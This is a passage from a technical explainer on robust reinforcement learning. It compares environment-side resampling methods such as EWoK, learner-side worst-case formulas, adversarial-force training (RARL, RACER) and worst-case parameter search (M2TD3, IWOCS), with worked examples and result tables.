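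EWoK uses the learner's own value estimates in place of the robust values in the theorem. An untrained value function often gives similar values to all N next states, so the choice among them is close to random and the agent sees something like the nominal environment. As the learner trains on resampled transitions, its estimates move toward robust values and the resampling becomes more targeted. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between learning and resampling converges when both steps are exact. In practice, a learner with a large replay buffer also trains on transitions that EWoK picked using outdated values.

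### One temperature for every state

The theorem has a separate κ for each state-action pair, but EWoK uses a single κ everywhere, so the effective radius varies between pairs. If the three next states were worth 10, 9 and 8 instead of 10, 6 and 0, with the same probabilities and κ = 5, the KL divergence would fall from 0.340 to 0.010. A fixed κ therefore lets the adversary change the transitions a lot where the next states differ widely in value, and very little where their values are similar.

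The temperature κ also has the same units as the values, so multiplying all rewards by 10 means κ must also grow tenfold to keep the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues used temperatures between 0.1 and 0.4, but these numbers are little guide to choosing κ for a task with a different reward scale.

Keeping the radius fixed requires finding the right κ at every step. Kim and Sreenath do this in a related method called RAPO. A small neural network estimates the temperature from the state and action, and a bisection search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates, then adjusts it until the KL divergence of the reweighted next states matches the radius. RAPO uses the result in the learning target, so it adds robustness at a different point in the training loop, but the same search would work in step 3 of EWoK.

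### The effect of drawing only a few next states

EWoK's kept states follow the tilted probabilities exactly only when N is infinite. With N = 2 in the example, the worst state can only be kept if it turns up in at least one of the two draws. The probability that both draws are the worst state is 0.01. The probability that it turns up together with the state worth 10 is 0.14, and EWoK then keeps it 88% of the time. The probability that it turns up together with the state worth 6 is 0.04, and EWoK then keeps it 77% of the time. In total, it keeps the worst state about 16% of the time, against 39% in the limit. The same calculation for other values of N gives the following:

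| Draws N | Probability of the worst state | Average next-state value | KL divergence from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 7.39 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 6.36 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 5.80 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 5.27 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0.39 | 5.13 | 0.34 |

Here, too few draws always make the training environment milder than the engineer intended. With ten draws, the KL divergence is about two thirds of its intended value.

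Lowering κ can only partly make up for this. EWoK can only keep a next state that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given state at least once in N draws is at most N times its nominal probability. The ratio of a state's new probability to its nominal one therefore can't exceed N. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it can't exceed ln N, which is 0.69 for two draws and 2.30 for ten.

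The real limit is often lower. If EWoK always kept the lower-valued of two draws in the example, it would select the worst state 19% of the time and the KL divergence would be 0.098. A radius of 0.340 is therefore impossible to reach with N = 2 at any temperature.

The same procedure is in use in a different field, with the sign reversed. *Best-of-n sampling* is a way to get better answers from a language model, in which the model writes n responses and the user keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping a response with probability proportional to e^(r/λ) instead, where r is its score. Replacing r with −v and λ with κ gives EWoK's step 3, so the mathematical results carry over. One of them bounds the KL divergence of the finite-n probabilities from the ideal ones:

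$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{worst}}\,\|\,P_N) \le \ln\Big(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{N}\Big)$$

Here P_N is the distribution of the kept state with N draws, and CV is the standard deviation of e^(−v/κ) under the nominal kernel divided by its mean. In the example, CV² is about 1.01. The bound for ten draws is 0.097 and the actual divergence is 0.012, so the bound is loose in this case.

The bound is much weaker at low temperatures, because a few rare states then have far larger weights than the rest. The paper also gives a simple sufficient condition for scores between 0 and 1. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest values among the next states of a single state and action, ten draws keep the divergence below 0.1 whenever κ is at least 0.62R, and a hundred draws do so whenever κ is at least 0.27R. In many simulators, R is much smaller than the gap in values across the whole environment.

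As κ approaches zero, EWoK always keeps the lowest-valued draw, which corresponds to ordinary best-of-n sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites a tighter limit on the KL divergence for this rule, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.40 for ten draws. It also gives an example with three outcomes in which best-of-n stays clearly worse than the ideal trade-off between score and divergence until n reaches about 50, while the soft version comes close to it if λ isn't too small. Kim and Sreenath likewise advise against taking the minimum over m sampled next states. Putting all the weight on one of the m samples gives a KL divergence of ln m relative to those samples, which violates the constraint if the radius is smaller than that.

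These limits apply to one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, Cliff Walking, a small grid game in which the agent walks to a goal along the edge of a cliff. In their version, a step goes in the intended direction 90% of the time, sideways 4% of the time on each side, and backwards 2% of the time. For comparison with EWoK, they computed a worst-case kernel with a radius of 0.4 by making the step toward the cliff as likely as the radius allows. For an agent walking along the edge, this raises the chance of a step over the cliff from 4% to about 31%. EWoK used five draws, so at any temperature it could raise that chance to at most 18.5%, the probability that at least one of the five goes over the cliff. EWoK therefore trained against a milder adversary than the one in the comparison. Ten draws would raise this maximum to 34%.

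### Deterministic simulators and unreachable states

Many physics simulators are deterministic, so all N draws of the next state are identical. Whichever draw EWoK keeps, the agent trains in the nominal environment, so N and κ have no effect.

This limit comes from the uncertainty set, and more draws would not remove it, because a KL ball around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also proves. EWoK's answer is therefore correct for a KL ball, but an engineer worried about a wrong simulator wants a different kind of robustness.

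A simulator with some randomness has the same problem in a weaker form, because next states with zero nominal probability stay impossible. In the corridor from the first section, the nominal simulator never drops the agent, so EWoK never drops it either, and the agent still learns to go left. The engineer could add a slip to the simulator with a probability of 0.001 per step. Near the end of the corridor, where the next position is worth about 1 and the dead end 0, a temperature of about 0.43 raises the slip probability to 0.01 in the limit of many draws. The KL divergence of that change is only 0.014, but ten draws are not quite enough to produce it at any temperature, because the probability that they include a slip is just under 0.01.

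### Adding noise to the simulator

Since the tasks in their experiments were deterministic or nearly so, Wang and colleagues made them random before training. They did so in a different way for each group of tasks:

- **Cliff Walking:** the original game always moves the agent in the intended direction, and they added the random steps described above.
- **Cartpole:** the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the cart's position after each step.
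- **Walker tasks:** a simulated two-legged robot has to stand, walk or run. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the action, because noise in the state itself could put the robot into a physically impossible position.
- **MinAtar:** these are simplified versions of Atari video games, which appear in the first version of the paper. They relied on the games' existing "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

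The noise determines what the adversary can do. In Cartpole, all the draws for one step have the same pole angle and the same velocities and differ only in cart position. With the 15 draws used for this task, the most extreme is typically about 0.017 to one side. The adversary can nudge the cart a little at each step, always in the direction that is worse for the agent, but it can't tip the pole.

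The theorem therefore does not cover some of the changes engineers care about most. A heavier pole changes the velocities after each step. The nominal simulator produces only one set of velocities for each state and action, so the kernel with the heavier pole has an infinite KL divergence from the nominal one and lies outside the ball at every radius. The same is true of a walker with longer thighs. EWoK may still help with such changes, since a policy that copes with consistently unlucky transitions may also cope with somewhat different physics, but only experiments can show whether it does.

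The theory can cover a change in the noise itself, as long as the KL divergence is finite. Wang and colleagues also tested their walkers with the mean of the action noise shifted by up to 0.3. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a shift of 0.3 has a KL divergence of 1.125 for each action dimension. The walker has six, so shifting all of them together gives a total of 6.75. This is about three times 2.30, the maximum that resampling can reach with the ten draws used in these tasks.

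### Reaching states outside the nominal simulator

Another way to get different next states is to use several simulators. Kim and Sreenath call direct sampling from the tilted kernel infeasible in deterministic simulators, so they run an ensemble of these simulators with different physical parameters. The same action from the same state then leads to a different next state in each simulator, and together these next states are used in place of the nominal kernel. They include those of a robot whose mass or friction differs from the assumed value, which noise on the action would not produce. However, the ensemble covers only the variations that the engineer thought to include, and it does not represent random effects within a single simulator.

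The engineer can also choose a different uncertainty set. Huang and colleagues compare four common ones. Chi-square balls, like KL balls, only let the adversary reweight next states that the nominal model can already produce, while total-variation and Wasserstein balls also allow other next states. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. Around a deterministic transition, a Wasserstein ball lets the adversary replace the next state with a nearby one, which is a natural way to model slightly wrong physics. The worst case is harder to compute, because computing it requires searching the entire state space for each nominal next state, whereas EWoK only compares N draws.

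For total variation, a learner can imitate worst-case transitions by resampling a single nominal draw. The worst-case kernel in a total-variation ball moves probability σ from the highest-valued next states to the lowest-valued state in the environment. In *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiao and Li (2025) imitate this by observing one nominal next state and comparing its value with a threshold. The learner keeps the state if its value is below the threshold and replaces it with the lowest-valued state if its value is above. If the value equals the threshold, the learner replaces the state with just enough probability to bring the total probability of replacement to σ.

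In the three-state example with σ = 0.1, the threshold is 10. When the simulator returns the state worth 10, the learner replaces it with the state worth 0 with probability 1/7. The states' probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average value falls to 7.2.

The threshold depends on the nominal probabilities, which are unknown, so Jiao and Li estimate it from the same stream of transitions. For every state-action pair, their algorithm stores two numbers that bracket the threshold and one replacement probability. The right threshold changes whenever the values do, so training proceeds in stages, and the value function stays fixed within each stage. While the learner uses one stage's thresholds, it estimates the next stage's. The algorithm's memory use grows in the same way as that of an ordinary table of Q-values.

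This rule works in a deterministic simulator, where it replaces the only possible next state with probability σ. In the corridor with σ = 0.01, it would put the dead end into the learner's targets 1% of the time, which is the slip that the nominal simulator leaves out. However, the rule changes only the learning target. The agent continues from the nominal next state, so it never practises from the bad states. The learner also needs to know which state has the lowest value, which is easy with a table of values but hard with camera images or robot poses. Like R-contamination, the rule is conservative.

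## Do the two approaches compute the same thing?

The two approaches compute the same thing if they use the same uncertainty set and each calculation is exact. A learner-side method calculates the worst-case average of the next-state values with a formula, while an environment-side method estimates the same average by sampling. The trained policies can still differ because the two methods make different approximation errors and collect different data.

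### The KL ball

In the three-state example, the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and have nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Resampling with a temperature of 5 gave an average of 5.13 at a KL divergence of 0.340. A learner that knows the nominal probabilities and the radius can skip the resampling and use the KL formula from the second section. It multiplies each probability by e^(−v/5), adds the results to get 0.255, and computes

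$$-5\ln(0.255) \;-\; 5 \times 0.340 \;=\; 6.83 - 1.70 \;=\; 5.13$$

The value 6.83 is the threshold ω from the worst-case kernel. Wang and colleagues prove that ω always equals the worst-case average plus κβ. In the worst-case kernel, the logarithm of the ratio of a state's new probability to its nominal probability is (ω − v)/κ. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under the new probabilities, so it equals (ω − worst-case average)/κ. Setting this equal to β and rearranging gives the learner's formula.

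The learner also has to find the right λ. The slope of the formula in λ is the KL divergence of the resampled probabilities at temperature λ minus β, so the formula peaks where that divergence equals the radius β. Near the peak it is flat, with λ = 4 giving 5.04 and λ = 6 giving 5.07. The formula never exceeds the true minimum, so a poorly fitted λ makes the learner slightly too pessimistic. Resampling is more sensitive to the same mistake. With κ = 6 instead of 5, the average next-state value is 5.77, which is the correct worst case for a smaller radius of 0.224.

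### The total-variation ball

For a total-variation ball with σ = 0.2, the penalty is σ times the gap between the highest and lowest values, or 0.2 × 10 = 2. The regularised value is therefore 8.2 − 2 = 6.2. The worst-case kernel moves 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and the same average of 6.2.

The penalty stops being exact when σ exceeds the probability of the best state, here 0.7. At σ = 0.8, the formula gives 8.2 − 8.0 = 0.2. But an adversary can move only 0.7 of probability away from the best state and must take the other 0.1 from the state worth 6, so the true worst-case average is 0.6. At σ = 0.9, the formula gives −0.8, although no next state is worth less than 0.

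Unreachable states cause the same error at a small radius, as in the corridor. If the environment also contains a state worth 20 that the agent can't reach from its current state, the penalty formula gives 4.2 for σ = 0.2, but the correct value is still 6.2.

Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula. They describe the closed-form penalties of Derman, Kumar and their colleagues as a relaxation, because those penalties allow kernels with negative probabilities. The exact version is

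$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \;=\; \max_{\mu \ge 0}\Big\{ \sum_{s'} \bar P(s')\,\big(v(s')-\mu(s')\big) \;-\; \alpha_P\,\mathrm{spread}(v-\mu) \Big\}$$

Here μ(s') is an amount that the learner subtracts from the value of state s' before it computes the average and the spread. For total variation, the best μ caps the high values. At σ = 0.8, a cap of 6 turns the values into 6, 6 and 0. Their average is 5.4 and the penalty is 4.8, which gives the correct result of 0.6. In the example with the unreachable state, a cap of 10 leaves the average unchanged and gives the correct 6.2. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same formula for total variation. The exact method needs a small search for every state-action pair, whereas the simple penalty needs only one spread for the whole environment.

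### One radius or one temperature

The two methods agree at 5.13 only for this state-action pair. EWoK's single temperature gives a different effective radius at other pairs, whereas a learner with a KL ball normally keeps the radius fixed. In the previous section's example, where the next states are worth 10, 9 and 8, the nominal average is 9.6. EWoK with κ = 5 lowers it to 9.50, and the KL-ball learner with β = 0.340 lowers it to 8.98. Tuning the two methods to agree in one state therefore doesn't guarantee that they solve the same robust problem in another.

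A fixed temperature also has a learner-side counterpart, but the formula is different. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies both the usual uncertainty set and a *regularised* robust problem. In the regularised problem, the adversary may choose any kernel, but the agent's return increases by a multiple of the kernel's divergence from the nominal one. If that multiple is κ and the divergence is KL, the minimum is ω itself, which is 6.83 in the first example. EWoK has the same worst-case probabilities, but its environment doesn't add the divergence term, which is 1.70 here, so its learner gets 5.13.

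### Errors from a small number of samples

The nominal probabilities are usually unknown, but both methods can work from N draws of the next state. EWoK keeps one of the draws, while a learner using the KL formula can use all N, replacing the true average of e^(−v/λ) with the average over the draws. The table shows the average result of each method in the first example, with both temperatures fixed at 5.

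| Draws N | Average after resampling | Average of the learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.20 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.05 |
| 5 | 6.36 | 5.59 |
| 10 | 5.80 | 5.38 |
| 50 | 5.27 | 5.18 |
| No limit | 5.13 | 5.13 |

Both errors make training too mild. The learner's estimate is too high because −ln is convex, so the average of −ln over many noisy estimates is higher than −ln of the true average. The learner's column looks better partly because it assumes the learner already knows the best λ. If the learner has to fit λ to the same two draws, its average rises from 6.05 to 7.13, close to the result of resampling.

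In *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, Roch, Atia and Wang (2026) show that the learner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of draws, and then remove most of that error. They compute the estimate with N, 2N, 4N and so on draws, and combine the results with weights that cancel the leading error terms. In the simplest case, the learner doubles the estimate from ten draws and subtracts the estimate from five, which cuts the error in the example from 0.25 to about 0.03. An earlier technique removes the bias completely by picking the number of draws at random, but Roch and colleagues note that the expected number of draws can then be infinite.

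No such correction is available for EWoK, because some of the weights are negative and the simulator has to continue from one actual state.

### Which states the agent visits

The calculations so far concern a single update. After that update, the episode continues from the resampled state with EWoK, but from the nominal state with a learner-side method.

In the first example, the agent lands in the worst state after 10% of its steps in the nominal simulator and after 39% under the worst-case kernel. The ratio between these rates grows when the agent must take several such steps in a row. If a dangerous region lies three such steps away, the agent reaches it about once in 1,000 attempts in the nominal simulator and about 60 times under the worst-case kernel. A learner-side method may weight the region correctly in its targets and still have very little data on how to act there.

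For a learner with a table of values, how often the agent visits each state affects only the speed of learning. Each entry has its own update, so if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the entries converge to the same robust values regardless. A neural network shares its parameters across states and can't fit all of them equally well. It fits best where it has the most data, so how often the agent visits each state also influences the final policy.

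This difference is the correction that Kumar and colleagues derived for the visits in the robust policy gradient. EWoK's transitions make the correction unnecessary, apart from the errors described above. A learner that uses nominal data and omits the correction gives the worst state in the example about a quarter of the weight it should have. The correction disappears only if all states have nearly the same robust value, in which case robustness hardly matters.

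He et al. call the shortage of data on such states an *information deficit*. In their setting, the agent can only interact with the nominal environment one step after another, so it can't resample. They prove that learning can become exponentially hard when the states that matter after a change are almost unreachable before it. Their algorithm computes robust targets from nominal data and gives rarely tried actions a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate. The bonus sends the agent to unfamiliar states more often, but it can't make an unlikely transition more likely.

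Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming *fail states*, which give no reward and lead only to each other. The dead end in the corridor is one. The agent has nothing to learn there, so a pessimistic target gives it all the information it needs, and changing the visits adds little. Changing the visits matters much more when the agent can recover from bad luck, as when a robot stumbles but doesn't fall.

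### Resampling inside the learning target

The Q-learning algorithm that Jiao and Li published in March 2025 and revised in October 2026 combines the two approaches. It resamples next states but uses the resampled states only in the learning target.

With σ = 0.2, the threshold in the example is 10, and the learner replaces the state worth 10 with the state worth 0 with probability 2/7. This gives the kernel above, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and an average of 6.2. The rule is also exact at σ = 0.8, where the simple penalty is not. There the threshold drops to 6, the learner always replaces the state worth 10 and replaces the state worth 6 half the time, and the average is 0.6. Jiao and Li prove that the rule is exact in general. A single observed transition therefore gives an unbiased target if the threshold is correct.

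During stage k of training, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action from a fixed exploratory policy and observes the nominal next state s'.
2. The learner applies the replacement rule to s', using value estimates V from the end of stage k−2 and thresholds that it worked out for those values during stage k−1.
3. It moves Q(s,a) toward r + γV(x), where x is the substitute state.
4. It uses s' a second time, to work out thresholds for the newer value estimates from the end of stage k−1.
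5. The agent continues from s'.

At the end of the stage, the learner computes new value estimates from its Q-table.

Step 4 is a bisection search. The learner starts with an interval that must contain the threshold and counts how often the observed next state's value is above the midpoint. After a set number of observations of the same state-action pair, it compares the share above the midpoint with σ. If the share is larger than σ, the threshold must be higher, so the learner keeps the upper half. If it is smaller, the learner keeps the lower half.

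The two-stage delay follows from this search. The estimates from stage k−1 are complete only when that stage ends, and finding their thresholds takes all of stage k, so the learner cannot use them until stage k+1. If it updated its values continuously instead, the counts would mix observations compared with different values, and the thresholds would not match any of those values. The delay also keeps the data used to set a threshold separate from the later data the learner applies it to.

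The learner keeps an interval because a slightly wrong threshold can cause a large error. Suppose σ = 0.8. A threshold just below 6 would make the learner replace the states worth 6 and 10, with a total probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, while a threshold just above 6 would make it replace only the state worth 10, with probability 0.7. By storing both ends of the interval and the share of next states above each, the learner can compute the replacement probability for values in between, which here is (0.8 − 0.7)/(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5.

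Some error remains because the learner estimates these shares from a limited number of observations. Jiao and Li call this error resampling bias and show that it shrinks with the square root of the number of observations in each bisection step. The observations come from ordinary visits to the same pair during training, so the method never has to run the simulator several times from one state. It also avoids fitting a λ for each pair alongside the Q-values. Jiao and Li argue that this fitting slows down an earlier single-trajectory method because the λ estimates have to converge faster than the Q-values.

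The schedule is designed more for a proof than for practical use. In the first two stages, the learner's value estimates are zero, so it learns only the immediate rewards, and the first stage alone takes more than a third of the data. The analysis also assumes that the exploratory policy eventually tries every state-action pair, and a pair that the agent rarely tries slows learning for all of them.

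### What the choice depends on

Both approaches can target the same robust value, so the choice between them usually depends on which one an engineer can carry out accurately. EWoK needs a simulator that can run the same action from the same state many times. This is not possible with a fixed dataset or a physical machine unless the engineer first trains a model of the environment. Without such a model, the worst-case minimum has to be taken in the learning target, either with a formula or by using a substitute state.

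Where both approaches are possible, it is hard to tell from an experiment why one beats the other. A resampling method and a penalty method with the same nominal radius may differ in their effective radius at a given state, in how much sampling error weakens the adversary, and in which states the agent visits. A higher score for one method is evidence of a better objective only if the experiment controls for these differences.

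## How else can the training environment be made adversarial?

EWoK chooses among next states that the simulator already produces, so in a deterministic simulator it has only one to choose from. Other environment-side methods apply forces to the robot, alter its mass or friction, or replace the simulator with a learned model biased towards bad outcomes. They can therefore produce next states that have zero probability under the nominal kernel. But they have no formula for the worst-case kernel, so they have to find a bad environment by training or search, and either can fail.

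### A second agent that applies forces

An error in a simulator's physics often has the same effect as an extra force. If the real ground has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot moves as if something were pushing against its feet. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) based a training method, *RARL*, on this idea in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They train a second agent, the adversary, to apply forces to the robot, so they don't have to list everything that might be wrong with the simulator. At every step both agents observe the state and choose an action, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the first agent's.

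The engineer decides where the adversary's forces act and how large they can be. Pinto and colleagues used the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the HalfCheetah task, the adversary pushes on the torso and both feet, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot, it pushes only on the foot. The uncertainty set contains every transition kernel the adversary could produce with these forces, and the maximum force acts as its radius. The set is s-rectangular because the adversary chooses a new force in each state without knowing which action the agent is about to take.

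The agent trains for a number of iterations while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary trains while the agent's policy stays fixed, and the two keep alternating. Both learn with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that preceded PPO. The agent's learner receives ordinary states, actions and rewards, so the base learner is unchanged, but the method needs a second learner and a simulator that accepts outside forces.

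Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the standard physics and then changed the mass and friction. The RARL policies kept more of their return than ordinary TRPO policies did. In the unchanged simulator, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, while the best ordinary policy scored 5,093 and 5,418. On Hopper and a swimming task, the best RARL policy scored about 1% less than the best ordinary one.

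The adversary's behaviour made physical sense. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it pushed a tilted pole further over when the cart was still. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole and risked running out of bounds.

RARL is hard to train. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a common failure in which the adversary improves faster than the agent and produces disturbances that become too aggressive. Alternating updates can also cycle instead of converging.

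### When the adversary is too strong

An agent learns by comparing the rewards of different actions. If the adversary can knock the robot over no matter what the robot does, every action gets about the same reward, and the agent learns little from comparing them. The robot also spends most of its time on the ground, so the agent gets very little data about walking.

How hard the adversary should push the agent depends on the state. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from a hard push on open ground, but the same push on the bridge is fatal. If there is a slightly longer way round, hard pushes near the bridge teach the agent to take it, which is the purpose of robust training. If the bridge is the only way across, the pushes make the task impossible even with unlimited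 training. A single force limit for all states will therefore be too low on open ground or too high on the bridge.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, make the adversary hold back when the robot is already in trouble. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r + R(s)\big)$$

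where r is the agent's reward and R(s) is a risk score for the current state. The score adds up how far certain features of the state have passed a threshold. For a walking robot, one term is the amount by which the torso's height falls below 1.2, and another is the amount by which its speed exceeds 2. The adversary loses reward while the robot is in danger, so it gains less from pushing a robot that is about to fall. Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite rule, with a stronger adversary in risky states, and training on their walking task became unstable.

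RACER also changes the learner. Its base learner, SAC, trains two networks to estimate Q and uses the lower estimate, which guards against overestimation. Under attack, the two estimates diverge and the lower one becomes far too low. RACER therefore adds a penalty on the squared difference between them, divided by their average size so that the penalty works for any reward scale.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished policies by freezing them and training a new adversary against each one. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five training runs. QARL is an earlier refinement of RARL, on which RACER builds, that adjusts how rationally the adversary acts during training.

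| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but its lead over the next best method is always smaller than its own standard deviation. Five runs are too few to be confident about differences this size. The penalty on the two networks also has an irregular effect. With the weight Wu and colleagues chose, 0.0001, the robustness scores were higher on all four tasks than with no penalty. With 0.001 they were lower on all four, and with 0.01 they were higher again, which suggests that noise between runs explains part of the result.

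RACER also needs someone to write down what danger looks like for each robot. Schott and colleagues replace the hand-written thresholds with a condition on what the agent could still achieve. They call an attack *α-reward-preserving* if, for a given state and action,

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{nominal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

Each Q here is the return of the best policy for its environment, which is either the environment under attack, the one under the strongest attack in the uncertainty set, or the nominal one. If the nominal return is 10 and the worst-case return is 2, an attack with α = 0.6 must still let the agent achieve a return of at least 6.8. Setting α = 0 allows every attack in the set, and α = 1 allows only attacks that don't lower the return of a well-adapted agent. The adversary can therefore push hard on open ground but only gently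 on the bridge.

The value of α also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Suppose a risky route is worth 10 nominally and 2 in the worst case, and a safe route is worth 9 and 5. If each attack leaves exactly the minimum return, then with α = 0.6 the risky route is worth 6.8 and the safe one 7.4, so the agent takes the safe one. With α = 0.8 the values are 8.4 and 8.2, so it takes the risky one. In general, the agent takes the safe route when that route's worst-case gain over the risky one exceeds α/(1 − α) times its nominal loss.

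If the uncertainty set is so large that every route is worthless in the worst case, the agent gains nothing by leaving its nominal route and keeps to it for any α above 0. It can still learn to recover from disturbances along the way. In a small grid world with a large uncertainty set, ordinary robust value iteration produced an agent that avoided the path to the goal, while the agent trained with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

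With neural networks, the adversary can't compute these returns exactly. Schott and colleagues train a network to estimate the return for each possible attack strength, and at each step they look for the largest of 40 candidate strengths that meets the condition. They then draw the strength at random, mostly from below that limit, so that the network is also trained on other strengths.

Schott and colleagues tested this only on HalfCheetah, with three training runs and attacks on the agent's observations. Agents trained with α = 0.6 did better at every attack strength than agents trained with randomly chosen strengths. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. The definition also covers attacks on the transitions, but they leave those experiments to future work, so it is not yet clear how much the idea helps against changed dynamics.

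### Random and worst-case physical parameters

Engineers often know which physical quantities they are unsure about and can vary them directly, which requires a simulator with adjustable parameters but no force model. Domain randomisation, the simplest version, draws new parameters at random for each episode from ranges the engineer sets. It leaves the base learner unchanged and has no adversary to destabilise training. The robot's mass also stays constant within each episode, so the agent does not prepare for impossible robots whose mass changes between steps, which a rectangular uncertainty set would allow. *Taming the Adversary* points out that the results depend on the chosen ranges.

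As in the corridor, a policy with a good average can fail badly at one end of a range. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, compared domain randomisation with M2TD3, a method that searches for the worst parameters. They tested every policy on a grid of parameter values and recorded its average and worst returns.

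| Task (number of uncertain parameters) | Average: randomisation | Average: M2TD3 | Worst point: randomisation | Worst point: M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (1) | 932 | 966 | 318 | 822 |
| InvertedPendulum (2) | 918 | 613 | 57 | 356 |
| Ant (2) | 6,320 | 5,440 | 1,640 | 4,130 |
| Walker (2) | 4,540 | 4,720 | 2,310 | 3,140 |
| Small HalfCheetah (1) | 8,110 | 6,000 | 6,760 | 5,270 |

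On the pendulum with two uncertain parameters, domain randomisation scored 918 on average but only 57 at the worst parameter values. M2TD3 had the better worst case on 13 of the study's 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had the better average on 13. On the other six tasks, including Small HalfCheetah, domain randomisation had the better worst case even though it does not optimise for it. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is generally less stable than optimising an average.

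M2TD3 builds on TD3 by giving the value network the physical parameters ω as an extra input, so it estimates Q(s,a,ω), the return of an action if the robot had those parameters. The network's gradient with respect to ω shows how the estimated return would change if, for example, the robot were slightly heavier. At each update, the policy moves in the direction that raises the estimated return, and the parameters move in the direction that lowers it. The policy receives only the state, so it doesn't need to know the real robot's parameters after training.

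A gradient search for the worst simulator parameters can get stuck at ones that are only locally the worst. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidate sets of parameters and trains the policy against the worst one. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. Using one candidate instead of five lowered the worst-case return on the one-parameter pendulum from 822 to 577. The simulator draws its parameters at random early in training and near the candidates later, so the value network becomes more accurate near the worst cases.

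Zouitine and colleagues separate the two searches completely. Their method, *IWOCS* (incremental worst-case search), never trains the agent and the adversary at the same time. It starts from one transition kernel, such as the nominal one, and repeats the following steps:

1. An ordinary learner solves the ordinary problem for the newest kernel and returns its value function Q.
2. For every state and action, IWOCS takes the lowest of the values that the learner has found so far, one for each kernel.
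3. The candidate policy picks the action for which this lowest value is highest.
4. A search over the uncertainty set finds the kernel under which the candidate policy earns the least.
5. If the policy earns as much under that kernel as step 2 predicted, IWOCS stops. Otherwise it adds the kernel to its list and goes back to step 1.

In the 100-step corridor, suppose the slip probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.01. The first learner trains without slips and estimates a value of 1.01 for going left and 1 for going right, so the candidate policy goes left. The search then finds that a slip probability of 0.01 hurts this policy most, cutting its return to 0.37. A second learner, trained with this slip probability, estimates 0.37 for left and 1 for right. These are the lowest estimates for each action across the two learners, so the new policy goes right. It earns 1 under every kernel in the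 set, and the loop stops.

Step 2 can be too optimistic. Suppose an action leads into a room with two doors, and the reward is behind the left door under one kernel and the right door under the other. Each value function belongs to an agent that trained under one kernel and knows the correct door, so both give the room a high value, and the lower of the two is still high. An agent that doesn't know which kernel it faces will choose the wrong door under one of them. The values from step 2 never rise from one round to the next, but they can settle above the true robust value.

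In tasks with continuous states, Zouitine and colleagues use SAC for step 1. They keep its normal update but also train a value network without the entropy bonus, because the bonus differs in size between kernels and would distort the comparison in step 2. A value network is also unreliable in states that its agent never visited, so IWOCS ignores it wherever a model trained on the same data predicts the next state badly. If no value network is usable, IWOCS uses a policy trained with domain randomisation. For step 4, they use an evolutionary algorithm or, in one variant, an exhaustive grid search.

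The IWOCS experiments used 11 of the tasks from Tanabe and colleagues and the same total number of training steps, which IWOCS has to divide among its successive agents. The table scales worst-case returns so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Task (number of uncertain parameters) | Domain randomisation | IWOCS | IWOCS with grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (2) | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
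| Ant (3) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| HalfCheetah (2) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
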